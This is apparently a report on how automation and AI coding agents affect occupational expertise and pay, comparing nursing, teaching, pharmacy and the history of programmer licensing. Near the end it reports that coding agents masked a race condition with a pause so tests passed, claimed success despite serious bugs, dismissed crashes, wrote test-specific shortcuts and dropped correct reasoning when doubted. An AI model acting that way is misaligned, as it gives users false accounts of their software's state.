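The figures support the second part better than the first. Lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), also called *Expertise*, show that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 percent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 percent above it in 2018, an increase of about 150 percent over those eighteen years. The slides give the increase as 209 percent, which is the difference in percentage points. Drivers' pay fell by 5 percent relative to other workers' pay, but it didn't fall in real terms.

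Navigation also arrived at about the same time as Uber and other ride-hailing apps. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption*, tried to measure Uber's effect by comparing the 50 largest American metropolitan areas before and after the company arrived in each. Hourly earnings fell by up to 10 percent for drivers who worked for taxi companies and rose by up to 10 percent for self-employed drivers. They found no sign that taxi drivers lost their jobs, though the employment estimates were imprecise.

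Drivers could buy satellite navigation in all of these cities, with or without Uber, so navigation alone can't explain the difference. Most likely, navigation removed the need for local knowledge, and the apps then made it easier for people without that knowledge to become drivers.

### Where the model fits badly

Autor and Thompson's model assumes that one worker does all of a job's remaining tasks. Hospitals instead gave bed-making and feeding to aides. Registered nurses lost their simplest tasks to lower-paid workers rather than machines, and their numbers kept rising. This doesn't refute Autor and Thompson, because demand for hospital care was growing quickly, but it shows that employers can often choose how to divide tasks. Primary nursing suggests that the assumption holds best where simple tasks give skilled workers information they need for the hard ones.

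In the model, a job's hardest task decides who can enter, but Autor and Thompson measure the average of all its tasks. If a job lost many moderately hard tasks but kept its hardest one, its average would fall, yet newcomers would still need as much training. Autor and Thompson also couldn't tell how much of the change in an occupation's pay reflected changes in the pay of people who stayed and how much came from different people joining.

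Freund and Mann applied a similar approach to AI language models and estimate that the effects also differ among workers in the same occupation. In their estimates for office and administrative jobs, people who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and gain because more of the job now consists of what they do well.

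Autor and Thompson expect a similar split in software. A senior engineer would lose routine work such as standard code and simple debugging but keep the design decisions, so her pay would probably rise. A junior engineer's most expert task is writing code that works, so they expect her pay to fall, while more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. They also see a danger of never-skilling, since companies can't all hire engineers who gained their experience elsewhere. They think apprenticeships or something like a doctor's residency could provide that experience.

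Their argument implies that who can do the work depends on the hardest task the agent leaves to people, not on how much code it writes. If only a trained programmer can notice that a password reset link never expires, newcomers will need nearly as much training as before, even if they never write code. If the shop owner or the agent can notice it, directing agents may come to require much less training, as taxi driving did.

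## Pay when an occupation grows

If directing coding agents takes less training than programming did, many more people will be able to do it, but pay won't necessarily fall. Registered nursing was one of two occupations among the country's ten largest that paid more than the national average in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Teachers and pharmacists also grew in number, but their pay changed in different ways.

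### Three meanings of pay compression

People use "pay compression" to mean three things. One is a fall in an occupation's pay relative to other occupations. If nurses' pay rises by 10 percent over a decade while other professionals' pay rises by 30 percent, nursing pays less relative to other professions than it did before, even if every nurse got a raise.

The pay gap between beginners and veterans can also narrow. A hospital short of recruits might raise its starting rate from $30 an hour to $36 and leave nurses with twenty years' experience at $50. The hospital now pays more in total, but twenty years' experience adds only $14 an hour to the starting rate, down from $20.

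Finally, the average can fall only because many beginners have joined. Suppose a town has 80 experienced nurses earning $50 an hour and 20 beginners earning $30. The average is

(80 × 50 + 20 × 30) / 100 = $46.

The next year everyone gets a raise of $1, and 100 more beginners arrive at the new starting rate of $31. The average becomes

(80 × 51 + 120 × 31) / 200 = $39.

Average pay has dropped by 15 percent, although nobody took a cut and experienced workers still earn $20 more than beginners. When recruitment slows and the workforce ages, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Because average pay can mislead in any fast-growing occupation, careful studies compare people of the same age and education.

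### Entry, pay scales and women's work

The simplest way growth can lower pay is by making more people compete for the same jobs. This happens only when the number of workers grows faster than the amount of work, as it did for private duty nurses in the 1920s but not for hospital nurses after 1950.

American school districts, by contrast, use fixed scales that pay teachers almost entirely by years of service, as Hashim and Laski (2024) point out in *The Teacher Labor Market in Context*. A brilliant mathematics teacher earns about the same as a mediocre colleague who started the same year. Hoxby and Leigh argued that unions had narrowed teachers' pay in this way and so driven out the ablest women, who had the most to gain by leaving. A fixed scale need not lower average pay, but it makes an employer slow to respond when other industries start paying more for skill.

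Some sociologists argue that employers undervalue work because women do it, so pay falls as an occupation's share of women rises, even if the work stays the same. Others attribute low pay to crowding. In 1960 nearly 70 percent of college-educated women in the labour force were teachers or registered nurses, largely because other professions were closed to them. Schools and hospitals could therefore hire them cheaply. If crowding kept pay low, pay in both occupations should have improved once women could become lawyers and accountants.

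### When one hospital dominates the market

An employer that dominates its local labour market can hold wages down by hiring less, which economists call monopsony. Consider a hospital that employs 100 nurses at $40 an hour. No other nurse in town will work for $40, but one more would come for $41. The hospital can't easily pay her more than her colleagues, so it would have to raise everyone to $41. The extra nurse costs

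101 × 41 − 100 × 40 = $141 an hour,

made up of her own $41 and a $1 raise for each of the other 100. Unless her work is worth $141 an hour, the hospital leaves the job empty. It may well advertise the vacancy at $40 and complain of a shortage.

The same arithmetic helps explain why hospitals pay high rates for agency and app nurses. A temporary nurse at $70 an hour is much cheaper than a permanent one at $41 if hiring the temporary nurse doesn't raise everyone else's pay.

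A hospital's power over wages depends on how many nurses a raise would attract. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010), in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, measured this using a change in pay at Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals that was not caused by local conditions. They estimated a short-run elasticity of about 0.1, which means a 10 percent raise attracts only about 1 percent more nurses. At that elasticity, the hospital in the example would have to pay $44 an hour to attract its extra nurse, which would raise its total wage bill by $444 an hour. Nearby hospitals also changed their wages in response, as one would expect where a few employers compete for the same nurses.

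Taken literally, the estimate implies that a hospital that maximized profit would pay nurses about a tenth of what their work is worth, which is not believable. Nurses who can't change jobs within months may do so over several years, and a hospital that used all its power to hold down pay would eventually lose them. The estimate is better evidence that hospitals have some power over pay than of how much of that power they use.

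Hospital mergers give a more direct test. Prager and Schmitt (2019), in *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, compared pay in American areas where hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with pay in areas without mergers. They looked separately at the quarter of mergers that most reduced the number of competing employers.

| Hospital workers | Effect of these mergers on yearly pay growth | Pay after the merger, compared with no merger |
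|---|---|---|
| Nursing and pharmacy | 1.7 points slower | 6.3% lower |
| Skilled, non-medical | 1.1 points slower | 4.1% lower |
| Unskilled | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |

The pattern is consistent with employers having power over pay. A cafeteria worker can take a job at a school or a hotel, while a nurse's training is worth most to a hospital. Smaller mergers and mergers between hospitals in different areas had no measurable effect, so the likely cause is the loss of local competition, not the disruption of merging. Pay growth slowed less where unions were strong.

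The evidence for staff nurses is only indirect, because the nursing figures cover nursing administration and exclude most bedside nurses. The case is also weaker because Prager and Schmitt found no sign of the fall in employment after hospital mergers that the $141 example predicts. They think a better explanation is that nurses find it slow and difficult to look for another job, which lets a hospital underpay them without leaving posts empty.

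Earlier research on hospitals' power over nurses had mixed results, according to PYMNTS's *Monopsony Power in the Hospital Labor Market* (2025). A study of mergers by Currie and colleagues found no effect on nurses' wages, but nurses worked harder afterwards. A hospital with few competitors can gain as much by giving nurses more work as by paying them less.

Hospitals can also hold pay down by agreeing with one another, which is illegal. In 2006 nurses brought class actions against hospitals in Albany, Chicago, Detroit, Memphis and San Antonio, accusing them of sharing information about nurses' pay and conspiring to keep it low. The judge in Detroit found too little evidence of a direct agreement on wages but let the claim about sharing information go ahead. The Detroit hospitals settled for about $90 million in total, which doesn't prove that they lowered anyone's pay. Judges in Chicago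 and Memphis refused to let the nurses sue as a group, which made those cases much harder to pursue. In 2025 a Las Vegas jury convicted a home health executive of conspiring with competitors to fix nurses' wages.

Unions are the usual counterweight to employers' power to hold down pay. *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2026) estimates that, without collective bargaining, school districts' market power would put teachers' pay 7 percent below the level that is best for society, and that bargaining puts it 8 percent above. But in 28 percent of districts, teachers earn less than they would if public schools were not unionised. When a union wins high salaries in one district, that district hires fewer teachers, and the rest look for work in neighbouring districts.

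### Why teachers fell behind and nurses did not

Teachers and nurses make a useful comparison because both occupations are large, mostly female and open only to people with some higher education. Hashim and Laski tracked pay in both from 1968 to 2022 using a government household survey. To account for changes in the workforce's age, they compared each teacher or nurse with other professionals of the same sex, race, age group and education in the same area. They measured ability with test scores from several long-running surveys of young people, ranking each person from 1 to 10 within her generation.

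| | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay relative to comparable professionals | fell steadily further below 1 | stayed close to 1.2 |
| Numbers employed | about doubled, 1960 to 2000 | nearly six times as many, 1960 to 2019 |
| Share of the highest-scoring women who chose the occupation | from about 35% of those born in 1941–45 to about 15% of those born in 1963–64 | just under 10% throughout |
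| Average ability rank of women in the occupation | about 6.5 for most generations | from just under 6.5 for those born in 1963–64 to above 7 |

Teachers earned more than nurses until about 1980, and nurses later pulled ahead. Nursing grew much faster than teaching without its pay falling, so growth can't explain why teachers fell behind.

The other usual explanations don't fit well either. New careers for women should have drawn able women out of nursing as well as teaching, but about the same share of high scorers became nurses as before. Unions cover more teachers than nurses, which could explain why teachers' pay is more uniform, but the difference in union membership did not widen between 1990 and 2010 as nurses' pay became more varied. The number of pupils per teacher fell from 26.4 to 15.2, but teachers' average ability rank hardly changed, so schools did not simply hire more teachers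 of lower quality.

Hashim and Laski suggest two causes of their own. New technology, such as electronic records and automated infusion pumps, took over some of nurses' routine work and gave them more time for patients, while a teacher's day still looks much as it did a century ago. Nursing also developed better-paid specialities, such as nurse practitioner and nurse anaesthetist, whereas teachers usually have to leave the classroom to be promoted.

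These hypotheses fit the trends, but Hashim and Laski did not test them. Their data also count nurse practitioners and nurse anaesthetists as registered nurses, so some of nursing's advantage comes from a small group at the top. When they measured the spread of pay in a way that ignores the highest earners, the gap between the two occupations was smaller and appeared about ten years later. Funding may also be a cause, since health insurers paid for the growth of hospitals while schools depend on taxpayers.

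The comparison of female nurses with other professional women provides little evidence about whether employers undervalue women's work, because it would miss any undervaluation that affects both groups.

### What nurses earn now

The median registered nurse earned $46.90 an hour in May 2025, or about $97,550 for a full-time year. The spread is fairly narrow, with nurses near the top earning about twice as much as those near the bottom. In May 2024, when the median was $93,600, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $66,030 and the highest-paid tenth more than $135,320, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*.

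Much of that difference depends on where a nurse works. Average pay in 2025 was $150,280 in California and about $77,000 in Alabama and South Dakota, also a ratio of about two. Hospitals pay more than nursing homes, and both pay more than schools. The Bureau's survey of employers doesn't record experience, so it can't directly show how nurses' pay rises over their careers. But if location and type of employer account for so much of a narrow range, experience probably doesn't raise pay much.

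The survey doesn't separate nurses with associate degrees from nurses with bachelor's degrees either. Only some graduate degrees lead to much higher pay. The figures below are average yearly pay in May 2025.

| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse anaesthetists | 51,840 | $248,320 |
| Pharmacists | 321,970 | $140,920 |
| Nurse practitioners | 323,040 | $137,300 |
| Registered nurses | 3,379,720 | $101,420 |
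| College nursing teachers | 77,960 | $86,410 |
| Elementary school teachers | 1,388,390 | $72,650 |

A graduate degree raises nurses' pay mainly when it lets them do work that the law bars other nurses from doing. Nurse practitioners, who need one, earn about 35 percent more than registered nurses. College nursing teachers usually need one too, but they earn 15 percent less than registered nurses. Carnevale, Smith and Gulish (2018), in *Nursing*, found a similar pattern in older data. In 2015 dollars, staff nurses averaged $60,000 and nurse anaesthetists $153,000, but nursing instructors with graduate degrees averaged only $62,000.

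### Pharmacy became better paid and more equal

Pharmacy went through several changes that might be expected to lower pay. Women entered in large numbers, chains replaced small businesses, and schools produced many more graduates. In *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, Goldin and Katz (2016) traced the effects using census records and surveys of about 5,300 licensed pharmacists.

Women made up 8 percent of pharmacists in 1960 and about 55 percent by 2011. About 40 percent of pharmacists worked for themselves in 1966, compared with about 5 percent by 2011. Yet between 1970 and 2010, full-time pharmacists' earnings rose relative to those of doctors, lawyers and vets, for both men and women. Pharmacists earned 1.15 times as much as chiropractors in 1999 and 1.83 times as much in 2013.

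Goldin and Katz attribute this to how easily one pharmacist can now replace another. The owner of an independent pharmacy once knew his customers, mixed some of their medicines himself and had to work long hours. Manufacturers then took over the mixing, and computer records and prescription insurance let any pharmacist see what a customer was taking. A pharmacist could go home at the end of a shift and leave the work to a colleague. Employers no longer had a reason to pay a higher hourly rate to people who worked the longest hours, so part-timers no longer earned less per hour. In the surveys from 2000 to 2009, women earned about 24 percent less than men over a year but only about 5 percent less per hour.

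Pharmacists' pay also became very even. In 2011 it had the smallest spread of any occupation that paid more than $60,000 a year, and it hardly rose with age. Pay evened out because pharmacists could replace one another, but it didn't fall, and it rose relative to other occupations. Coding agents could make software workers replaceable in a similar way, if the agents' records let a second person pick up a task where the first stopped.

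This is evidence against the view that pay must fall when women enter an occupation, but it comes from only one occupation. Pharmacy also replaced its five-year degree with a six-year doctorate, with the last five-year class graduating in 2005, so some of the higher pay is compensation for the extra study. Demand for pharmacists was also rising quickly as the population aged and Medicare began to cover prescriptions.

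### Pharmacists' pay since 2010

The number of pharmacy degrees awarded each year rose by 58 percent between 2000 and 2010, from 7,260 to 11,487, and pay did not fall at first. The number of pharmacists rose from 266,410 in 2008 to 309,330 in 2017, faster than the population, according to *Examining the Pharmacist Labor Supply in the United States*. In Minnesota, new pharmacists' inflation-adjusted hourly pay peaked in 2010. *A 15-Year Ecological Comparison for the Hiring Dynamics of Minnesota Pharmacies* reports that starting salaries there rose by 18 percent between 2006 and 2020 while prices rose by 29 percent. Over roughly the same period, vacancies for full-time pharmacists fell from 10 to 1 per 100 pharmacies.

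Mark Bounthavong found that retail pharmacists' real pay fell by 16.6 percent from 2012 to 2022, while hospital pharmacists' fell by 2.5 percent (reported in Drug Topics, *Retail Community Pharmacist Wages Declined from 2012 to 2022*). Retail pharmacists earned about $5,000 a year more than hospital pharmacists in 2012, but less than them by 2022.

Bounthavong asked whether mergers between chains had given them the power to set wages, known as monopsony, and concluded that the evidence was unclear. Technicians' and aides' pay rose in the same shops. That fits monopsony, because an aide can find work elsewhere more easily than a pharmacist can. But it also fits a surplus of pharmacists, since the schools had not produced a surplus of aides. The modest fall in hospital pharmacists' pay suggests that a surplus isn't the full explanation, although many hospitals want extra training that a retail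 pharmacist may lack. Retail chains also had less money for wages, because the companies that manage prescription insurance decide what pharmacies receive for each prescription.

Pharmacists still earn more than the average healthcare practitioner, but the gap shrank from about 54 percent ten years ago to 30 percent in 2025, according to the industry analysts at Drug Channels (2026). The two remaining national drugstore chains have closed nearly 3,000 shops since 2018, and retail pharmacies employed fewer pharmacists in 2025 than in any year since 2010. Hospitals added 3,000 pharmacists that year, while retail pharmacies lost 8,200. The average pay of the remaining retail pharmacists rose by 3.2 percent, slightly faster than prices. If the closures mainly cut lower-paid jobs, part of that increase came from removing those jobs from the average rather than from raises.

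## Programming's earlier attempts to become a profession

Unlike nursing and pharmacy, programming grew without a licence, although programmers argued about exams, degrees and licences for most of that time. Between 1962 and 2019, American associations offered programmers a private certificate, proposed a compulsory state licence for data processing, and helped to create an engineering licence for people who write software. None of these became a normal requirement for getting a job.

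### A shortage of programmers

Employers complained of a shortage of trained computer staff as early as 1954, when Wayne University in Detroit held the first conference on training them. By 1967 the United States had about 100,000 programmers, and one industry study estimated that it needed 50,000 more immediately. Fortune magazine said programming was probably the country's best-paid technical occupation. Some New York companies gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them jobs on release.

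Many employers trained newcomers themselves, as hospitals had trained nurses. The System Development Corporation, which wrote software for the American air defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961 (Ensmenger and Aspray, *Software as Labor Process*). It had trouble keeping them, because smaller projects elsewhere were more interesting. Private schools also opened, and many admitted anyone aged 18 or older who had a high school diploma and paid the fee. Some companies refused to hire their graduates, and in 1970 a committee found that fewer than 60 percent of the graduates had found work in data processing (Honarvar, 2015, *An Institutional Analysis of the Formation of Jobs in Software Work*). Employers wanted experienced programmers but did not agree on what a qualified programmer needed to know.

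The first computer projects treated much of programming as clerical work. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes the method that Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann set out in the late 1940s. A scientist would carry out five steps, from stating the problem mathematically to planning how the machine would run the calculation. A "coder" would then write the instructions in a form the machine could read. On ENIAC, an early electronic computer built for the US Army, the coders were low-ranking women.

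This was the separation of planning from doing that Braverman later described, but it didn't last. The coders often had to go back to the mathematics to make a program work, and they learned the machine well enough to find its faults. Most companies eventually stopped distinguishing programmers from coders.

Employers then tried to identify talent with tests. IBM introduced its Programmer Aptitude Test in 1955, and it was the industry's usual test for years. The research behind such tests was weak. A review of studies from the 1950s found that good programmers had traits useful in any office job, such as attention to detail, and that a mathematics degree made no significant difference. The programmer Gerald Weinberg thought none of the tests was worth the cost of printing it.

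Employers still widely believed that programming talent was innate. They often cited a study of only twelve subjects in which the best programmers were many times more efficient than others. Ensmenger gives the ratio as 26 to 1, but his article with Aspray cites the same study for a ratio of 10 to 1.

### Technicians or professionals?

When Edsger Dijkstra, later a famous computer scientist, applied for a marriage licence in the Netherlands, officials rejected "programmer" as an occupation, so he wrote "theoretical physicist" instead. American officials had to settle a similar question because professional status affected pay.

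In 1967 the US Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal employment, classed data-processing staff as non-exempt, meaning they were entitled to overtime pay. American law exempts professionals from that requirement, so the commission was treating programmers as technicians.

In November 1970 the Department of Labor began hearings on how the overtime rules applied to computer workers. A job counted as professional if it normally required a college degree and involved independent judgement. An association of data-processing companies, which could have saved a great deal in overtime, argued that training and experience could replace the degree. The employees' representatives did not want professional status without the credentials. Honarvar reports that the department found that standards varied too much to treat programming as a learned profession, although it could exempt individuals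 with managerial duties.

In March 1971 a federal appeals court similarly classed six programmers at Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, as technical employees, noting that only two of them had a college degree. Westinghouse had argued that they were professionals and therefore could not belong to a union. In both disputes the employers wanted programmers to count as professionals because that would have made them cheaper to employ or kept them out of a union.

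### The Certificate in Data Processing

The first serious credential came from the National Machine Accountants Association, which renamed itself the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA) in 1962. Many of its members came from accounting, and it took the certified public accountant as its model. *50 Years of Professional Certification* (Albers, 2012) reports that the association gave its first exam for the Certificate in Data Processing at New York University in June 1962, and that 235 of the 340 candidates passed.

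Candidates needed three years' experience and certain college courses, but the association waived the course requirement until 1965. By the end of that year almost 7,000 people had taken the exam. The insurers State Farm and Prudential recognised the certificate, and the city of Milwaukee used it to set pay grades.

Applications fell by more than 85 percent when the association began to enforce the course requirement. The courses included English, mathematics, statistics and accounting, which many experienced programmers had never studied at college. The association relaxed the requirement, exempting people with three years' experience before 1965 and asking everyone else for two years of education after high school. Applications recovered to almost 3,000 for the 1968 exam.

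In 1970 the association tried again, announcing that from 1972 candidates for its certificate would need a bachelor's degree. The head of its West Tennessee chapter complained that he and about a third of his members had become ineligible. The American Nurses Association had met the same kind of opposition to its 1965 proposal. But programmers who disliked their association's policy could ignore the certificate, whereas nurses still needed a licence.

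By early 1976, 31,531 people had taken the exam and 15,115 held the certificate, according to *Professionalism* (1976), published in EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for data-processing managers. In the February 1975 sitting, only 675 of 2,096 candidates earned it. Employers doubted that the exam measured much. It had five sections of 60 multiple-choice questions, and the mathematics was mostly first-year algebra. Programmers often found the computer questions easy and the accounting questions hard. The DPMA could not pass a resolution requiring its own certification officials to hold the certificate.

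EDP Analyzer argued that good programmers might avoid the certification exam because their employers already knew their worth and they could fail it. Over time, the certificate attracted more people who hoped it would make up for a lack of education or experience. Employers who knew this had little reason to prefer certified applicants, so good programmers had even less reason to take the exam.

### Two rival associations

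The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which university researchers founded in 1947, required a four-year degree for full membership from 1965. Its leaders thought programmers should base their claim to professional status on the theory of computation, as engineers did on physics. The Data Processing Management Association (DPMA) instead wanted a practical standard for people who ran payrolls and billing systems.

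In 1966 the ACM's council considered warning employers against relying on "examinations designed for subprofessionals", a clear reference to the DPMA's certificate. An ACM committee then objected to the word "professional" being used for the exam, and the DPMA removed the word from its literature. The DPMA also conceded that it would be presumptuous to treat the certificate as proof of competence or a requirement for a job.

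Many business programmers had no more respect for the ACM. One described its leaders as "a bunch of guys with their heads in the clouds". Most programmers ignored both groups. A Wall Street Journal survey in the late 1960s found that only 13 percent of data-processing staff belonged to any professional society.

In 1973 eight societies, including both rivals, founded the Institute for Certification of Computer Professionals, which took over the exam. According to Honarvar, its members still disagreed about what any kind of software worker needed to know. The institute added a separate programming certificate, which made little impression, and merged its certificates into one in 1994. By then companies such as Novell and Microsoft were certifying people in the use of their own products.

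### The bill to license data processors

Some certificate holders lost patience and asked the states for a compulsory licence. In December 1974 the Society of Certified Data Processors, one of the institute's founding members, sent state legislatures a model bill. Under the bill, nobody could "practice data processing or any branch or part thereof" without a licence. Applicants would need either a four-year degree in data processing and three years' experience, or five years' experience and a pass in a certification exam. People already working in the field would have two years to qualify, but those with at least twelve years' experience would only have to register.

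The society's president, Kenniston Lord, argued that an occupation is not a profession until it can remove a bad practitioner. He said existing codes of ethics were "all missing one key element—teeth". He also pointed to new privacy laws, which regulated computer records but not the people who handled them.

Most programmers who expressed a view opposed the bill. In a survey of readers of the trade newspaper Computerworld, 72 percent were against licensing. The Association of Computer Programmers and Analysts said it supported voluntary certificates but would fight a compulsory licence, which it thought might lead to unions. An official of the equipment manufacturers' association also spoke against the bill, but Honarvar found no other sign of lobbying by the industry and thinks none was needed. Only three states acted on the proposal. Massachusetts rejected it, and Florida and New Hampshire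 never enforced it.

The newsletter EDP Analyzer quotes a California legislative committee chairman who had received licensing bills from astrologers, hypnotists and massage therapists, all of whom said a licence would benefit the public. He said they generally offered no proof that existing practitioners were incompetent. According to the newsletter, nobody had yet made that case about programmers either, though the public had suffered from badly designed computer systems.

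The bill would also have required most working programmers to qualify. It fully exempted only people who had started by about 1962, when there were few programmers. States that licensed nurses usually exempted those already in practice.

### The software engineer's licence

The next attempt used an existing licence. Every American state licenses professional engineers, and in 1998 Texas added software engineering to the branches it licensed. The Texas board asked the ACM and the Computer Society of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, to help define what an exam should test. The two had been working since 1993 on a shared body of knowledge, a curriculum and a code of ethics for software engineers.

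The ACM's council came out against licensing in May 1999 and left the joint committee in June 2000. It feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and it thought nobody yet knew how to guarantee that.

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* reports the findings of an ACM task force on software that could endanger lives. To get a licence, an engineer usually needs an accredited degree, a pass in an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, four years' experience and a pass in a second exam on professional practice. The first exam covered chemistry, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers study. The exam body had dropped essay questions after legal challenges, and the task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could test the skill needed for safety-critical software. Revising an exam also took about three years, by which time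 much of its content would be out of date.

The task force's strongest objection was that the law would exempt almost everyone it was supposed to cover. Nearly all states let engineers employed by a company work without a licence, a rule usually called the industrial exemption. Federal employees are exempt too. The licence matters mainly to engineers who sell their services to the public or sign designs that a state agency must approve, such as plans for a bridge. In 2001, about 40 percent of civil engineers held one, but only 10 percent of electrical engineers did. Most people who write software for aircraft or pacemakers work for manufacturers, so they wouldn't have needed a licence.

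According to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the Texas licensing board developed a software engineering exam with the society and two IEEE bodies. NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and the council ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blames the fundamentals exam, which many competent software engineers were not prepared to take. Software engineers who still want an engineer's licence can take the computer engineering exam instead.

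The low turnout fits the task force's prediction, but it doesn't show which objection mattered most. Programmers who didn't legally need the licence would have had little reason to study thermodynamics for it, and probably little reason to take even an easier exam.

### Kraft's argument

The sociologist Philip Kraft thought that talk of professional status served managers more than programmers. His *Pushing Professionalism* (1974) starts with how employers control other workers. An assembly line, for example, sets the pace of work, so the factory needs fewer foremen. Programmers had escaped this kind of control because their work was hard to learn and few managers, even those who had been programmers, could tell a good program from a bad one.

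Managers therefore needed programmers to control themselves, and encouraged them to think of themselves as professionals. But doctors had won their status by controlling entry to medicine and the terms on which they worked. Kraft argued that managers instead wanted common job descriptions, training and certificates that employers would control, and no licence, which he called "a profession without professionals". Managers also divided programming into many grades and presented them as a career ladder, which gave them promotions to hand out. Kraft compared programmers with schoolteachers, whose administrators had long told them that professionals did not join unions.

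In his 1977 book *Programmers and Managers*, Kraft extended the argument to structured programming, in which programmers build a program from small blocks, each with one way in and one way out, instead of letting it jump from any line to any other. Kraft called it "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt", because a manager could give each block to a different person and check it separately. But Dijkstra, the method's best-known advocate, promoted it on technical grounds, because it helped programmers establish that a program was correct.

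Some of the evidence supports Kraft. The companies in the overtime hearings and the Westinghouse case wanted programmers to be called professionals without having the credentials. At a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, one speaker called for mass-produced software components, and many managers said openly that they wanted to depend less on individual programmers.

Other evidence counts against Kraft. EDP Analyzer warned managers that professional status would probably raise salaries and make staff more likely to leave. The DPMA began its certificate to raise the standing of its own members, and certificate holders wrote the licensing bill. Kraft based his claim that programmers were indifferent partly on his own survey, which he admitted might not be representative.

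Ensmenger and Aspray object that Kraft mistook managers' plans for results. Every few years someone announced a new method for making programming predictable, which suggests that the earlier ones had failed. Languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, which let programmers write in a form closer to algebra or English than to machine instructions, were supposed to make skilled programmers unnecessary. Instead they removed tedious work and left more time for design, which raised programmers' status. In 1965 the computer scientist Willis Ware estimated that at least half of programming time went on analysing and defining the problem. On that estimate, a language that made all the remaining work instant could at most halve the time. The rise in status also fits Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, which predicts higher pay when a job loses its easier tasks.

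### What happened to programmers

Kraft feared that programmers who accepted the managers' idea of professionalism would see their pay, hours and conditions get worse. Pay, at least, held up. In 2008 Bill Gates told Congress that Microsoft's unfilled engineering jobs were "very, very, very high-paying", though he had a reason to stress this because he was arguing that companies needed more foreign engineers. Estimates of the number of American information technology workers by 2000 ranged from just under 2 million to more than 5 million, depending on which jobs they included.

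Programmers did lose job security. Until the early 1980s, large computer companies commonly promised stable employment and retrained staff whose skills had gone out of date. Honarvar describes how they abandoned these practices. IBM cut its workforce by more than 45 percent between 1986 and 1994. Companies increasingly expected workers to keep their own skills current, and software workers had no association strong enough to negotiate over this. Few minded much at first, because another job was usually easy to find. Kraft was right that programmers lacked collective protection, but this did not make them badly paid as long as demand kept growing.

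### Why no licence took hold

Programmers' associations disagreed about whether the core of the work was mathematics or business. This was a more basic difficulty than the one most often blamed, that the knowledge changes too fast for any exam. Rapid change was a real obstacle to the engineer's licence, but Honarvar points out that other occupations have kept their identity through great technological change. Nursing is one of them.

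Law and Kim's explanation, that firms can judge the people they hire, is only partly true of programming and fails for nursing. In the 1960s employers could not predict who would program well, and Kraft thought they could not judge the code either. But they could see whether the payroll came out right and dismiss a programmer if it kept going wrong.

Weak liability also reduced the demand for credentials. According to the ACM task force, American courts had consistently refused to let people sue programmers for malpractice, on the grounds that software engineering was not a licensed profession with standards to judge them by. An employer who hired an unqualified programmer therefore ran less legal risk than a doctor who let the wrong kind of nurse give an injection. But weak liability cannot be the original reason programmers were unlicensed, because the courts' reasoning depended on there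 being no licence.

The industrial exemption largely explains the failure of the engineer's licence, but not that of the 1974 bill, which would have covered employees too.

A single association might have done better, since Carollo and colleagues found that states became more likely to license an occupation soon after its members formed a state association. But its members would have had to want a licence, and most of the Computerworld readers surveyed did not. Programmers could usually find jobs without one, whereas New York's nurses were short of work when they asked for a compulsory licence.

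A shortage of workers doesn't always prevent licensing. It didn't in nursing after the war, when registered nurses already had a title, approved schools and a shared exam, so a compulsory licence threatened very few of them. Programmers had none of these, and a licence would have put many of their jobs at risk. People who direct coding agents have no shared exam either, and each year without one adds to the number who would have to be exempted from it.

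## What skill remains when AI writes the code

An exam for people who direct coding agents would have to test the expertise the rest of the job requires, because the agent writes the code. In Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, the hardest task left to people determines who can enter the occupation and what it pays.

### Six parts of the job

The shop owner who wants customers to be able to reset their passwords has to do six things, or hire someone to do them. Only some of them require a programmer.

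| Part of the job | In the password example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Noticing that customers who forget their password give up and leave | Knowledge of the customers |
| Specifying it | Saying that the reset link should expire after an hour and work only once | Knowledge of what could go wrong |
| Supplying context | Telling the agent that the accounts of trade customers are in an older system | Knowledge of this shop's software |
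| Checking | Trying an expired link, then looking for faults that no customer would notice | Programming and security knowledge |
| Integrating | Adding the change without breaking the checkout page that a colleague is rebuilding | Knowledge of how the whole system fits together |
| Answering for faults | Repaying a customer after a thief gets into her account | Authority and money, and enough skill to find the cause |

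The owner is probably better than a programmer at deciding what to build. Specifying it is harder than it looks, because she will ask for links to expire only if she knows that an old link in someone's inbox is a danger. If the agent makes links expire without being told, she doesn't need to know this.

Checking is hard because serious faults often don't show when the software runs. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by the senior Microsoft engineers Russinovich and Hanselman, describes a program that was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program run at once and sometimes act in the wrong order. The AI agent inserted a short pause. This can make the crashes rare enough for the tests to pass, but the fault is still there, and a beginner might mistake the pause for a repair.

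The agent conceded that its reasoning was wrong when the user challenged it. But Russinovich and Hanselman report that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user doubts it, so a beginner who asks "are you sure?" learns little from the answer. In other projects they saw agents claim success when the code had serious bugs, dismiss crashes as irrelevant, and write shortcuts that worked only for particular tests. Newer agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone still has to notice the ones that remain.

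### More code than finished software

Output data suggest that the remaining human work now limits how much software gets finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, with data up to March 2026. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

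The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

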